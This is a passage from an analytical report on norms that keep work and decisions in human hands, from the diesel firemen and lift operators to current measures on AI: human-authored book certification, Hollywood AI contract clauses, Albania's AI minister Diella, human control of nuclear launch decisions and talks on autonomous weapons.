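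The 1937 agreement preserved most of the firemen's jobs for about 27 years, far longer than any protection the musicians won. It lasted because the railways feared a wider conflict with the drivers, guards and signalmen, whom they still needed to run the trains. The firemen's own work gave them little leverage. They also had almost no say over how the railways operated, so theirs is close to a pure case of participation without influence. But their long defence did win better terms for those who lost out. A fireman of 50 in 1964 could expect to finish his career on the railway, while a cinema organist of 50 in 1930 had no such prospect.

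### Lift operators

Operators once drove lifts by hand, stopping them level with each floor and opening the doors. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (2015), by the public radio reporter Steve Henn, describes how automatic lifts replaced the operators. An automatic lift existed by 1900, but passengers who found no operator inside walked straight out. In 1945 a strike by New York's operators kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in taxes. Building owners then demanded lifts that could run without operators, and manufacturers tried to reassure the public. Their advertisements showed children and grandmothers pressing the buttons, and they fitted lifts with a large red stop button, a telephone, and a recorded voice that told people what to do.

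Henn attributes the half-century delay to public discomfort, but engineering was probably at least as important. Early automatic lifts could not handle crowds. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* reports that an Otis construction supervisor who applied for a patent in 1950 still thought them "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. From the 1920s some buildings had used lifts that ran automatically at quiet times and with operators in the rush hour, according to the historian Lee Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Time's *Goods & Services* describes the Otis system that solved the problem by sending more cars up in the morning and down in the evening. It cost only 2.5 per cent more to install than lifts with operators, so owners who overcame passengers' fears could save the operators' wages at little extra cost.

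Owners dealt with those fears gradually. In 1954 the New Yorker reported that many new automatic lifts would have operators at first, until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes the article, whose writer preferred a talking lift to a talkative operator because the lift would never tell jokes or sell sweepstake tickets. Passengers got used to the machine while an operator was still there and saw other people ride safely, so they came to expect less danger and stopped objecting.

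People had objected to the performance of driverless lifts, in the sense used by Friis and Riley. They were afraid of falling, and few seem to have thought that a lift ought to have a human driver. In 1953 a Chicago union representing 4,000 operators and starters appealed to the tenants of office and apartment buildings for support, according to a clipping reproduced by the Pessimists Archive. But the owners chose the lifts, and they would save the wages. New York had 35,000 lift operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, by their union president's estimate in a news report reposted by Realtime1960s. The same report describes young women who refused to enter an empty lift and waited for half a dozen others to get in. Operators had also served as witnesses and guards, though hardly anyone had counted this as part of the job, and some buildings installed television cameras to do it instead.

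The strike of 1945 shows that using leverage can be risky for workers. It made clear how badly the city needed its operators, which gave owners a strong reason to replace them. A threat to stop work protects people best when no machine is close to being able to do their jobs.

Such complete disappearance is rare. The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 American census that automation had eliminated, according to the World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017). But this count leaves out some losses, because a census category can survive when most of the people in one branch of it lose their work, as the category of musicians did when cinema organists vanished.

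### Comparing the cases

The table lists these cases with the earlier ones. "Cost gap" means what someone could save or gain by using the machine or, in sport, by breaking the rule.

| Case | Human hand part of the product? | Violations visible? | Rivals excluded? | Cost gap | Support from law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torah scrolls | Yes | To trained checkers | Yes, from ritual use | Huge per scroll, small per household | Religious law only | Kept |
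| Amish farm rules | No, but part of a way of life | Yes, to neighbours | Yes, within a district | Substantial | Little | Rules kept, many farm jobs lost |
| Swiss mechanical watches | Yes, to buyers | Yes, on inspection | Only from the "Swiss made" label | More than tenfold | Yes, for the label | Kept as a luxury |
| Chess players | Yes | Often not | Yes | No saving, but cheats can win prizes | Little | Kept |
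| Athletes without drugs | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Large gains for cheats | Some | Athletes kept, rule often broken |
| Tennis line judges | No | Yes | Yes | Varies with the event | None | Mostly lost |
| Ribbon weavers | No | Loom yes, ribbon no | Not abroad | Several ribbons at once | Strong | Lost after up to 80 years |
| Yorkshire croppers | No | Yes | No | Large | Until 1809 | Lost within a few years of repeal |
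| Cinema musicians | No, to most audiences | Yes | No | Equipment repaid in months | Contracts only | Mostly lost within 8 years |
| Recording musicians | Yes | Mostly | Nearly all | Royalty of up to 2.5% | Mixed, later hostile | Small fund won |
| Diesel firemen | No | Yes | Not other transport | One wage per engine | Contracts, until 1963 | Lost after about 27 years |
| Lift operators | No | Yes | No | Nearly a full wage | Little | Lost within about 20 years |

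The clearest difference between the cases where human work survived and those where it was lost is whether a person's involvement is part of the product. A printed scroll can't be used in its ritual and a computer's move is worthless in a chess match, but a lift without an operator still gives most passengers everything they want. The Amish are the main exception. Their corn is the same as anyone else's, but their limits on technology survive because members value the way of life that goes with them and can exclude those who break them.

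Control over who could take part also helped protect human work, as it did for the scribes, the chess federation and the recording musicians. But tennis authorities had the same control and still dropped line judges. The law delayed the loss of work for weavers and croppers but didn't change what customers wanted. How easily people could spot a violation explains surprisingly little about whether the work survived, because spotting one helps only if somebody is prepared to act on it. Anyone could see that a cinema had no orchestra or that a lift had no operator, but most people kept using them.

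Whether human work survives depends more on who pays for it and how often than on how much more it costs than the alternative. A handwritten scroll costs hundreds of times as much as a printed copy, but congregations still buy them because they want a scroll written by hand and buy one only once in decades. A lift operator cost a building owner only a modest wage, but the owner paid it every week for a service that tenants would not miss for long, and the job disappeared.

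These judgements rely partly on hindsight. In 1925 a cinema manager might have said that the orchestra was part of the show, and in 1975 few people would have said that a spring and gears helped make a watch worth buying. Watchmakers later persuaded buyers that they did, but the musicians' union spent nearly $1 million trying to persuade audiences of the value of live music and failed. So the feature that best predicts survival is partly something a campaign has to create, and nobody can identify it in advance with much confidence.

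These 12 cases are also not a random sample. Historians remember the Luddites because they were violent, and many trades that disappeared without conflict are missing. With five features and so few cases, some pattern would probably appear by chance. The comparison is better for finding weaknesses in a proposed norm than for estimating its chance of success.

A more serious limit is that each of these machines replaced only some human abilities. The musicians' union shrank from 146,326 members in 1929 to 101,111 in 1934, then grew to 232,000 by 1948. Leiter attributes part of this recovery to the end of Prohibition in 1933, after which nightclubs and restaurants wanted live bands. Most of the lost cinema jobs never came back, but musicians could recover because other employers still needed people who could play. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, people who lose one kind of job may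 find no other employer who needs them, and they will have less to withhold when they try to defend the jobs that remain.

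## Norms now being tried in culture and work

Since 2023, writers, actors, dockworkers and schools have responded to AI with labels, entry rules and contracts meant to keep work for people. They have mostly acted while employers still needed those people, whereas New York's cinema musicians called for a boycott only after audiences had been watching sound films for years. Few of the AI measures are more than three years old, so their wording is easier to judge than their effects.

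### Certifying that a person wrote a book

The Authors Guild, an association of American writers, began certifying its members' books as "Human Authored" in January 2025. In early 2026 it opened the scheme to anyone whose book comes out in the United States. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* and Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) describe how an author makes the claim:

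1. The author opens an account. The Guild has already verified its members' identities, but anyone else must prove theirs to an outside company and pay $10 per title.
2. The author registers a book and signs a licence promising that people wrote the text, apart from a trivial amount such as spelling corrections. Each co-author signs separately.
3. The Guild gives the book a registration number, lists it in a public database and lets the author print the mark on the cover.
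4. Anyone who suspects a false claim can report it, and the Guild can sue for breach of contract and trademark infringement.

The Guild does not examine manuscripts, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-written text. It limits authors to ten titles a year unless they get special permission. This limit mainly hinders people who publish machine-written books in bulk.

The mark covers the words of a book but not the ideas behind them. When the Authors Guild announced the wider scheme, its definition let authors use AI for brainstorming and outlining. The Guild's current rules accept this only "at a very high level" and treat using AI to develop characters or plot as outside the spirit of the scheme. But the signed promise concerns only the text, so a novelist who let AI invent the story and then wrote every sentence alone could probably still register the book.

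By early March 2026, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles as human-written through the Authors Guild, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*. Britain's Society of Authors launched its own version that month. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that over 1,400 authors and 2,000 books were registered in the first six months, which means about one in nine of the society's roughly 12,000 members had joined. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November and had registered nearly a hundred authors by the next morning, according to Degen (2026) in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*.

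These figures could help a norm form, since a public register shows hesitant authors how many others have made the promise. But many authors who never use AI have not registered, so readers cannot tell from a missing mark whether an author used AI. If most human authors did register, readers might begin to distrust books without the mark, and authors would feel some pressure to register. That distrust would also hurt authors who had written every word themselves but never heard of the scheme.

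### Whether a promise is enough

Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, argues in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that certifying a work as human-written means little without independent checks. Friedman worries less about scammers than about legitimate authors who are not entirely honest. After talking to small presses that run detection software on their authors' work, Friedman guesses that 25 to 50 per cent of nonfiction works contain some AI text. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, replied that most authors are honest and that few would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars in liability for a false certificate.

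Suppose a false claim would bring an author $500 in extra sales, and getting caught would cost $100,000. Lying pays if the chance of getting caught is below 0.5 per cent, and an author who uses AI alone at home may well face a smaller risk. The Guild would also struggle to sue often. Rasenberger puts the cost of any lawsuit at six figures or more. After the identity check, which costs about $2, the Guild keeps about $8 of a non-member's $10 fee. If each non-member registers one title, it needs fees from about 12,500 of them to pay for one $100,000 case.

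The scheme may work well enough for now because authors gain little by cheating. Friedman knows of no study showing that certified books are worth more in the market. If readers began to pay extra for them, more people would have a reason to lie.

Some rival schemes also rely on a promise. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes a seal that costs $50 a year and is based on a pledge. It also describes a cover artist who swore that a picture involved no AI and turned out to be lying. Verify My Writing instead runs text through Pangram, a leading AI detector, and awards its seal to work that scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing.

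A detector can do harm in a scheme whose members are mostly honest. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of AI-written books and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If 200 of 10,000 registered books are AI-written, it flags 180 of those and 98 that people wrote, so more than a third of the accused authors are innocent. Publishers have cancelled several books over suspected AI text, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), and many authors fear a false accusation. Degen, who worked on the Canadian scheme, says much of the early search for cheats has targeted emerging authors of colour.

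Degen rejects the demand for proof and defends the label as a promise from writer to reader, which is a reasonable description of it. A promise is worth most when the reader already knows the author and the author has a reputation to lose, so the label helps newcomers least, and they are also the easiest to mistake for machines.

### Credits in film and labels in music

Film-makers have started to make similar promises on screen and in interviews, though viewers have no way to check them. The 2024 horror film *Heretic* ended with a credit stating that its makers had used no generative AI, and the 2025 television series *Pluribus* included the line "This show was made by humans." AV Club's *VisionQuest showrunner assures everyone the only AI on the show is fictional* (2026) reports that the head writer of a Marvel series made such a promise in a September 2026 interview.

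Companies that buy or insure films have more power to demand evidence of human authorship, because they can turn a film down. gen-ai.news' *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (2026), which summarises a producer's account, reports that distributors, insurers and lawyers now expect such proof. They mainly want to avoid legal liability, so their demands could outlast public disapproval of AI but could also disappear if the law became clearer.

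Leading figures in Hollywood are moving towards a weaker rule. The producer Kathleen Kennedy brought together Oscar winners, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley for private talks. Rushfield (2026), who took part, reports in *First Look* that the group's first public framework favours AI under human control. Most studios could probably accept that more easily than a ban, but "control" could mean anything from directing every shot to approving a finished scene.

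Since June 2025, the streaming service Deezer has labelled albums containing fully AI-generated tracks and kept those tracks out of its recommendations, using software that recognises the output of the main music generators. In November 2025 it reported receiving about 50,000 such tracks a day, roughly a third of everything delivered to it. Under this system human musicians don't have to prove that their work is human-made, but it works only while the software can keep up with new generators. It also misses songs that combine human and machine work.

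Independent musicians have begun to call their work "Human-First". Anyone can use the phrase, as Cynthia Zhu, co-founder of the music company HeartMuLa, points out in a guest article for Hypebot, *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026). Zhu proposes that an organisation with nothing to sell should define it, as the Open Source Initiative does for open-source software. Musicians would then make specific declarations when they upload a song to a distributor, which could close the accounts of those who lied. A bare statement that a song involved AI is no use to listeners, because it covers both a tool that adjusts the volume and a synthetic lead singer. Zhu's plan would make false claims riskier, but outsiders can't inspect how somebody made a recording the way they can inspect a software licence.

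People don't yet agree on what to call AI-free work either. In *Zuzai, a new word, indicates the absence of AI*, Esselstyn (2026) proposes "zuzai" and hopes it might spread as "vegan" has since 1944, but concedes that this is unlikely.

### Rules about who may take part

An awards body can exclude machine-made work without having to persuade the public to avoid it. In 2023 the Recording Academy ruled that only people can win a Grammy, and that the human contribution to a work must be meaningful and more than trivial. The Authors Guild is stricter and allows its mark only on work where the machine's contribution is trivial. A song with AI-generated backing could therefore win a Grammy, but a novel with an equally large AI-written part could not carry the Guild's mark.

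The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, was more cautious at first, announcing in April 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, but that voters should consider how central a person was to the creative work. In 2026 it tightened the rules for the next awards. Actors can compete only for roles that people demonstrably performed with their consent, and people must have written the scripts in the writing categories. The rules protect the most visible jobs but leave studios free to use AI for much other work, such as visual effects.

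In January 2026, Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or substantially by AI. It asks users to report suspicious tracks and reserves the right to remove them on suspicion alone. Its customers often use it to support particular musicians, so it loses little by refusing machine-made songs. The ban protects that market, but people can still upload rejected tracks elsewhere.

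Schools have tried to protect students' own effort by restricting AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Teachers can enforce such rules fairly well in class but hardly at all for homework done on pupils' own devices. The bans might still teach children that some work is worth doing themselves, but pupils who see classmates ignore the rule every evening may learn that nobody takes it seriously.

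### Contracts

Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and its actors for 118, partly over AI. Under the writers' agreement, studios may not treat AI output as literary material or source material. A studio that gives a writer a draft written by AI must disclose this and can't use the draft to reduce the writer's pay or credit. A studio can't require writers to use AI, but writers may choose to if the studio agrees. The two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

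The clause on drafts removes much of the financial incentive to break the norm. Without it, a studio could generate a first draft and pay writers only for a rewrite, which usually pays less than an original screenplay. The agreement also requires at least three writers for most television writing rooms, and six for seasons of 13 or more episodes, unless one writer writes every episode. These minimums protect jobs directly, but six writers could still spend their time polishing machine-written scenes.

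The actors' agreement similarly limits what a studio saves by using a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of a performer. The performer must consent to a reasonably specific description of how the studio will use the replica. If the studio made the replica with the performer's help during a job, it generally pays for the days the performer would have worked. The terms are weaker for synthetic performers, characters that AI generates without copying any recognisable person. A studio that wants to use one in place of an actor must notify the union and bargain over it, but the union can't veto its use.

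A studio that could make whole films with synthetic performers would have much less reason to accept such terms. Both agreements lasted three years, so the unions had to renegotiate in 2026 and will have to again whenever a contract expires. The terms they can win each time depend on how much a strike would still hurt the studios.

American dockworkers have won stricter terms. In October 2024 a three-day strike by the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas. In February 2025 the union's members approved a new contract that runs until September 2030. It forbids fully automated equipment but allows machines that people partly control, under agreed procedures. According to news reports at the time, it also guarantees at least one union worker for each semi-automated crane that employers add.

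That guarantee ties a job to a machine, as the diesel firemen's agreement did. The dockworkers are in a stronger position than the firemen were because their work still moves the cargo. But every semi-automated crane lets employers learn to do more with fewer people, and shippers can send some goods through other ports if the protected ones become too expensive.

### Why Starbucks brought staff back

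Imas uses Starbucks to argue that customers will keep paying for human company. In April 2025, its chief executive, Brian Niccol, told investors that the company had wrongly assumed equipment could make up for the labour it had removed from its shops. Starbucks slowed its spending on new equipment and later committed more than $500 million to extra staff hours over a year.

Niccol's statement supports a narrower conclusion than the one Imas draws. The machines helped baristas make drinks and did not replace them, so understaffed shops may simply have been slow. Customers who disliked waiting might have been just as happy with faster machines. But Starbucks also wanted warmer service, with ceramic mugs and handwritten notes on cups, which fits the idea that people value the encounter with a barista.

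American sales at established shops were growing again by early 2026, but by then the company had done more than add staff. It had also shortened the menu, dropped the extra charge for non-dairy milk, cut back on discounts and closed some shops. It had introduced software that decides the order in which baristas make drinks, which they used to decide themselves.

### A disputed claim of hand-drawn work

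In November 2026 the fashion house Dior released an animated advertisement by the French director Sylvain Chomet. Dior's creative director called it "all hand-drawn", and the company published footage of the artists at work. Viewers soon accused the makers of using generative AI, pointing to oddly drawn details such as hands. In *Sylvain Chomet’s Dior Ad Faces AI Accusations And We Apologize*, Lang (2026) revisited the trade site Cartoon Brew's earlier coverage in light of the suspicious images.

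Chomet and his producer, Aton Soumache, denied the accusation. Soumache said that 20 artists, six of them animators, had worked on the film for seven months, but acknowledged using "an automated interpolation system" for a very small part of the process. Such software creates the frames between two drawings. Only some versions use AI (Lang, 2026, *Chomet Denies AI Use In Dior Ad, Cites 'Automated Interpolation'*), and neither man named the tool. Nobody has shown that the filmmakers used generative AI, though the film was evidently not all hand-drawn in the ordinary sense.

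Lingala (2026) observes in *How to deal with humanwashing?* that commenters were angry mainly because they thought Dior had deceived them. If so, the backlash is better evidence of a norm against false claims than against using AI. Lingala uses "humanwashing" to mean advertising human work while quietly using AI to cut costs. Companies that do this may respond to a scandal like Dior's by using less AI, but they could also just stop advertising human work.

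The studio's footage did not reassure the doubters. Genuine film of someone drawing can't show who made the other frames, and viewers know that AI can fake such film. A narrower claim would have been easier to defend, such as that people drew every main pose and software filled in some frames between them. But it would have impressed fewer customers, especially if even slight AI involvement sharply lowers what buyers will pay for art, as Mandel and Imas found.

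### The closure of decomp.dev

Decompiling a video game means working backwards from the finished game to readable source code. Hobbyists do it to understand old games, preserve them or adapt them to new machines, and a moderately large game used to take a team years. On 15 October 2026, the founder of decomp.dev, a site that tracked these projects, announced that the site would close. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, Koebler (2026) attributes the closure to AI having made the work too easy.

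The founder, who goes by Encounter, gave a more specific reason. Encounter accepts that AI can speed up decompilation considerably when used well, but blames people who copied unfinished projects and had AI complete them with little effort or understanding, according to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026). Others rushed out barely working versions of games while volunteers were still decoding them. The site had displayed each project's progress as a percentage to keep volunteers motivated, but Encounter wrote that this became "a hollow numbers game" once AI could raise the percentage with little effort.

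Hardly anyone here was trying to save on wages, so the case shows that a shared practice can break down without the commercial competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People wanted to be first, get attention or just have the finished game. The volunteers had also made their code free for anyone to copy, to encourage contributions, so they could not exclude people who ignored their customs. Unlike a chess federation, which can ban a cheat, these projects had no way to keep a finished copy off the internet.

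The loss is smaller than the headlines suggest, because the site is an index and closing it doesn't stop anyone from decompiling a game by hand. But volunteers lost a shared place to see one another's work, and with it the evidence that others were still putting in the effort. Encounter also found it impossible to keep track of which projects people were leading. Without that knowledge, volunteers can't form the empirical expectation that a norm depends on.

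### Proof of human work as infrastructure

McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that proof of human work should not be left to luxury brands. They expect cheap AI to reduce the value of ordinary office and creative work, and some buyers to pay more for work they know a person did. Workers could then earn that premium only by proving their part in the work, so whoever controlled the proof would have power over their pay.

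They would base the proof on what they call constitutive human presence, meaning that a person's judgement, attention or responsibility is part of what the buyer is paying for. For example, a patient pays for a therapist's attention but may not care whether software typed up the notes. Unlike a simple AI-free label, this standard allows for work that combines people and AI.

McGurk and Khachaturov set out five requirements for such a system:

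- It records how people did the work, since examining the finished product can't establish that.
- It distinguishes authors, reviewers, people who bear legal responsibility and people who deal with the client.
- It confirms a worker's role without continuous monitoring.
- Workers can take their records with them when they leave a platform.
- Independent auditors check any system that scores how human someone's work appears.

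Part of the technology for verifying human authorship exists. Content Credentials, a standard for images, video and other files, attaches a signed record to a file of how it was made and edited, and software can detect changes to that record. But a camera's signature can't show who chose the picture, and a signed document can't show whether its author copied the words from a chatbot on another screen. Software that logs a writer's keystrokes has the same weakness, because a person can retype a machine's text at a natural speed.

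The first and third requirements are therefore in tension. An employer could establish what a translator did by recording their screen all day, but McGurk and Khachaturov rightly reject this as surveillance. They propose keeping only the minimum record needed to support a claim. For someone who works alone, that may be little more than a signed promise, as with the Authors Guild.

The system would also be least reliable for the workers who most need it, such as remote writers, designers and translators, because nobody sees them work. By contrast, a patient in the room can see the therapist, and professional registers already list the doctors and lawyers who are responsible for their decisions.

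McGurk and Khachaturov acknowledge that the premium may support only a small number of jobs. They expect much of the demand to come from people who profit from AI, and the rest from institutions that need someone to be accountable. Care workers, many of them migrants on low pay, may be least able to afford certification even though their work depends most on a person being there. Platforms might also keep the premium for themselves. These problems are good reasons to give workers a say in any such system, but they also make it doubtful that proof of human work could protect most people's incomes.

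### Finding something to compare with

None of these measures had a comparison group, so any good results might have happened without them. Authors who certify their books may already have loyal readers, in which case their books would sell better even if nobody noticed the mark. Dockworkers might have kept most of their jobs until 2030 without the new clauses, because automating a port takes years. The evidence also overrepresents disputes, because reporters cover a disputed advertisement and ignore the hundreds that nobody questions.

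A single case can still disprove a general claim. Dior's experience shows that footage of artists at work does not always settle a dispute, and decomp.dev shows that customs are not necessarily safe where money is unimportant. It is much harder to learn from a single success, because many other things could have caused it.

Better comparisons are possible. A bookseller could show the Human Authored mark to a random half of visitors to each certified book's page and compare sales. Researchers could compare the dockworkers' ports with those on the American west coast, where a different union has accepted automated terminals, although the ports also differ in size and trade. Starbucks tried extra staffing in some shops before others, so it may already have useful figures if it did not choose the shops most likely to improve.

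New York's school ban may offer the best opportunity for a study, because it applies only through middle school. Researchers could follow pupils just below and just above the cutoff and test how well both groups write without AI. They could also ask pupils whether they think their classmates use it and whether they would think less of someone who did. A change in those answers would be the first sign that an official rule was becoming a social norm.

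## Norms now being tried in politics and government

New York could restrict AI in its classrooms with a single decision because it runs the schools. A government has the same power over every public office, and its courts don't face cheaper competitors. But governments also want to save money on administration, which affects judges and clerks most, and they compete with one another for growth and military strength, which affects soldiers most.

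### The right to a human decision

Few laws explicitly require a judge to be a person, because until recently there was no need. In his annual report for 2023, the American chief justice, John Roberts, contrasted judging with calling lines at tennis. A ball lands in or out, he wrote, but legal decisions often involve grey areas that need human judgement. This argument for human judges depends on machines handling grey areas badly, so it will weaken as they improve.

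The European Union has had a more general rule since May 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or legislation authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

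A government can therefore exempt itself by passing a law. Germany has done this narrowly since 2017, letting its authorities fully automate a decision only where legislation allows it and an official would have had no discretion.

The word "solely" leaves another gap in Article 22. If any signature counted as human involvement, the article would not cover permits that the planning officer signs without reading the AI's drafts. European data protection authorities advise that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a ministry whose officers nearly always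 follow a machine's recommendation.

Economic competition is now loosening these rules. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave most of the significant decisions about people to machines, provided that those people can get a human to intervene afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms use the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision, as part of a package meant to make Europe more competitive.

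### Whether people think an AI judge is fair

*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2022) reports two experiments in which 1,822 people read about a legal case that either a human or an algorithm would decide. Participants accepted that the algorithm would be faster and cheaper, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court before them. They trusted the algorithm least in emotionally complicated cases.

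In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) varied whether the judge was human or AI, whether the parties got a hearing, and whether they could understand the ruling. People thought human judges were fairer, but a hearing and an understandable ruling narrowed the gap. An AI judge that offered both seemed roughly as fair as a human judge who offered neither. People preferred human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough, and less because they felt humans would listen better.

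Those objections are also about performance. Araujo and co-authors (2020) asked 958 Dutch adults about specific decisions in the media, health and justice, and respondents often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. Miller and Keiser (2021) found that Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably when few police officers were Black. People who expect unfair treatment from officials have little reason to defend a norm that keeps those officials in charge.

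Given these results, the strong moral objection that Friis and Riley found to AI in administrative judges' work looks less secure. The participants also had no case of their own at stake. A tenant facing a two-year wait for a human judge might well accept a machine's ruling next week. Paying for enough judges to hear people promptly and explain their rulings would probably do more to sustain the norm than a campaign against AI judges.

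### Albania's AI minister

Some people have tried to put AI into political office. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* traces the attempts back to 2017, when a Russian YouTuber petitioned to put a virtual assistant on the presidential ballot. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI minister called Diella, which had started that January as a chatbot on the government's website. He promised it would make public tenders incorruptible.

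Albanian law did not allow Diella's appointment because the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The president's decree left Diella off the list of ministers and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Rama therefore legally holds whatever power Diella has. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the opposition Democratic Party said it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court.

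On 18 September 2025 Rama played parliament a speech by Diella, an avatar in traditional dress. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini 2025) quotes the avatar as saying that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members shouted in protest, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. The opposition also disputed that year's election result, so its protest is weak evidence of a principled objection to AI in office. *Albania’s AI Minister Cannot Fix What Citizens No Longer Trust*, published by Social Europe, says many Albanians outside parliament saw the appointment as an "empty gesture" from a government they distrusted.

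The project has since run into legal trouble that has little to do with AI. In December 2025 a court placed senior officials of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest and other restrictions as part of a corruption inquiry. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha sued for €1 million. Bisha had licensed her face and voice for the chatbot but says nobody told her about the ministerial role. The government rejects her claim.

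By August 2026, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency behind Diella, Albania's AI minister, over rigged tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that nobody had been indicted and that the suspect contracts did not include Diella's development. The government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

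Diella has apparently decided nothing, so the case can't show how an AI would govern, but it does show how an AI title can obscure which people are in charge. If Diella ever scored tenders, whoever set the scoring rules would influence every contract, and a losing bidder might not know whom to question. Yet in a September 2026 speech to the United Nations, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama himself said that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that behind every decision affecting the public there must be a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it.

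Albania's plan for AI assistants in parliament is less theatrical than its AI cabinet member but could affect human influence more. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* describes 83 assistants, due by the end of 2026, that would each brief a member of parliament on missed sessions and suggest responses during debates. Members would keep their seats and votes, but a system supplied by the government would shape what they know and say.

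International rivalry gives Albania reasons both to expand AI's role in government and to keep it under human oversight. Being first brought Albania prestige, including an award at a summit in Dubai in February 2026. But Albania also wants to join the European Union by 2030 and has promised to align its laws with the EU's, which require human oversight of high-risk AI. A group of states that controls entry can spread a norm this way, at least to countries that want to join.

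### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans need to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that this was the two countries' first such statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement includes no way to check whether either side complies.

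The statement with Xi is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions, which includes the warnings and advice a leader receives. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president may have only minutes to respond. If AI systems identified an attack and ranked the possible replies, the president would still decide but would have little basis for disagreeing with the systems.

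Rivalry between states threatens the norm of human control over nuclear launches less than most other norms, because leaders have their own reasons to keep that decision for themselves. The exception is a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible in that case, though by most accounts a few officers are still involved in the final step. Fear of a faster enemy could push states towards removing people from that step.

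The two governments have done little to build on the statement. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in May that China had raised AI when Xi met President Trump in October 2025 but no further talks had followed. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) urged them to reaffirm the commitment when they met in Beijing that month. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House's account of the meeting dealt mainly with economic ties, although Trump said they had also discussed nuclear arms control. Silence about the commitment does not help either side stay confident that the other will keep it.

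### Autonomous weapons

States have made less progress on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was enough to block a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons.

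The parties instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028, starting in 2027, to draft an international instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss government called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. During the conference, it had appealed to states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

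The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. That share of states is far above any tipping point in the laboratory experiments, but the states outside the majority include those with the most to gain from such weapons. Holding out may help those states win battles, whereas players who held out in the naming game lost money.

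Supporters could write a treaty without the objectors, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty helped to make landmines disreputable and reduced their use for many years, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. Then in 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which was not bound by the treaty.

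Countries could also comply with a treaty on autonomous weapons while machines still choose the targets. A weapon is not autonomous under the usual definition if an officer approves each target, even with little thought. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported on Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army disputed the account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, people approved every strike but had almost no influence over whom the army attacked.

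### AI-written arguments in public debate

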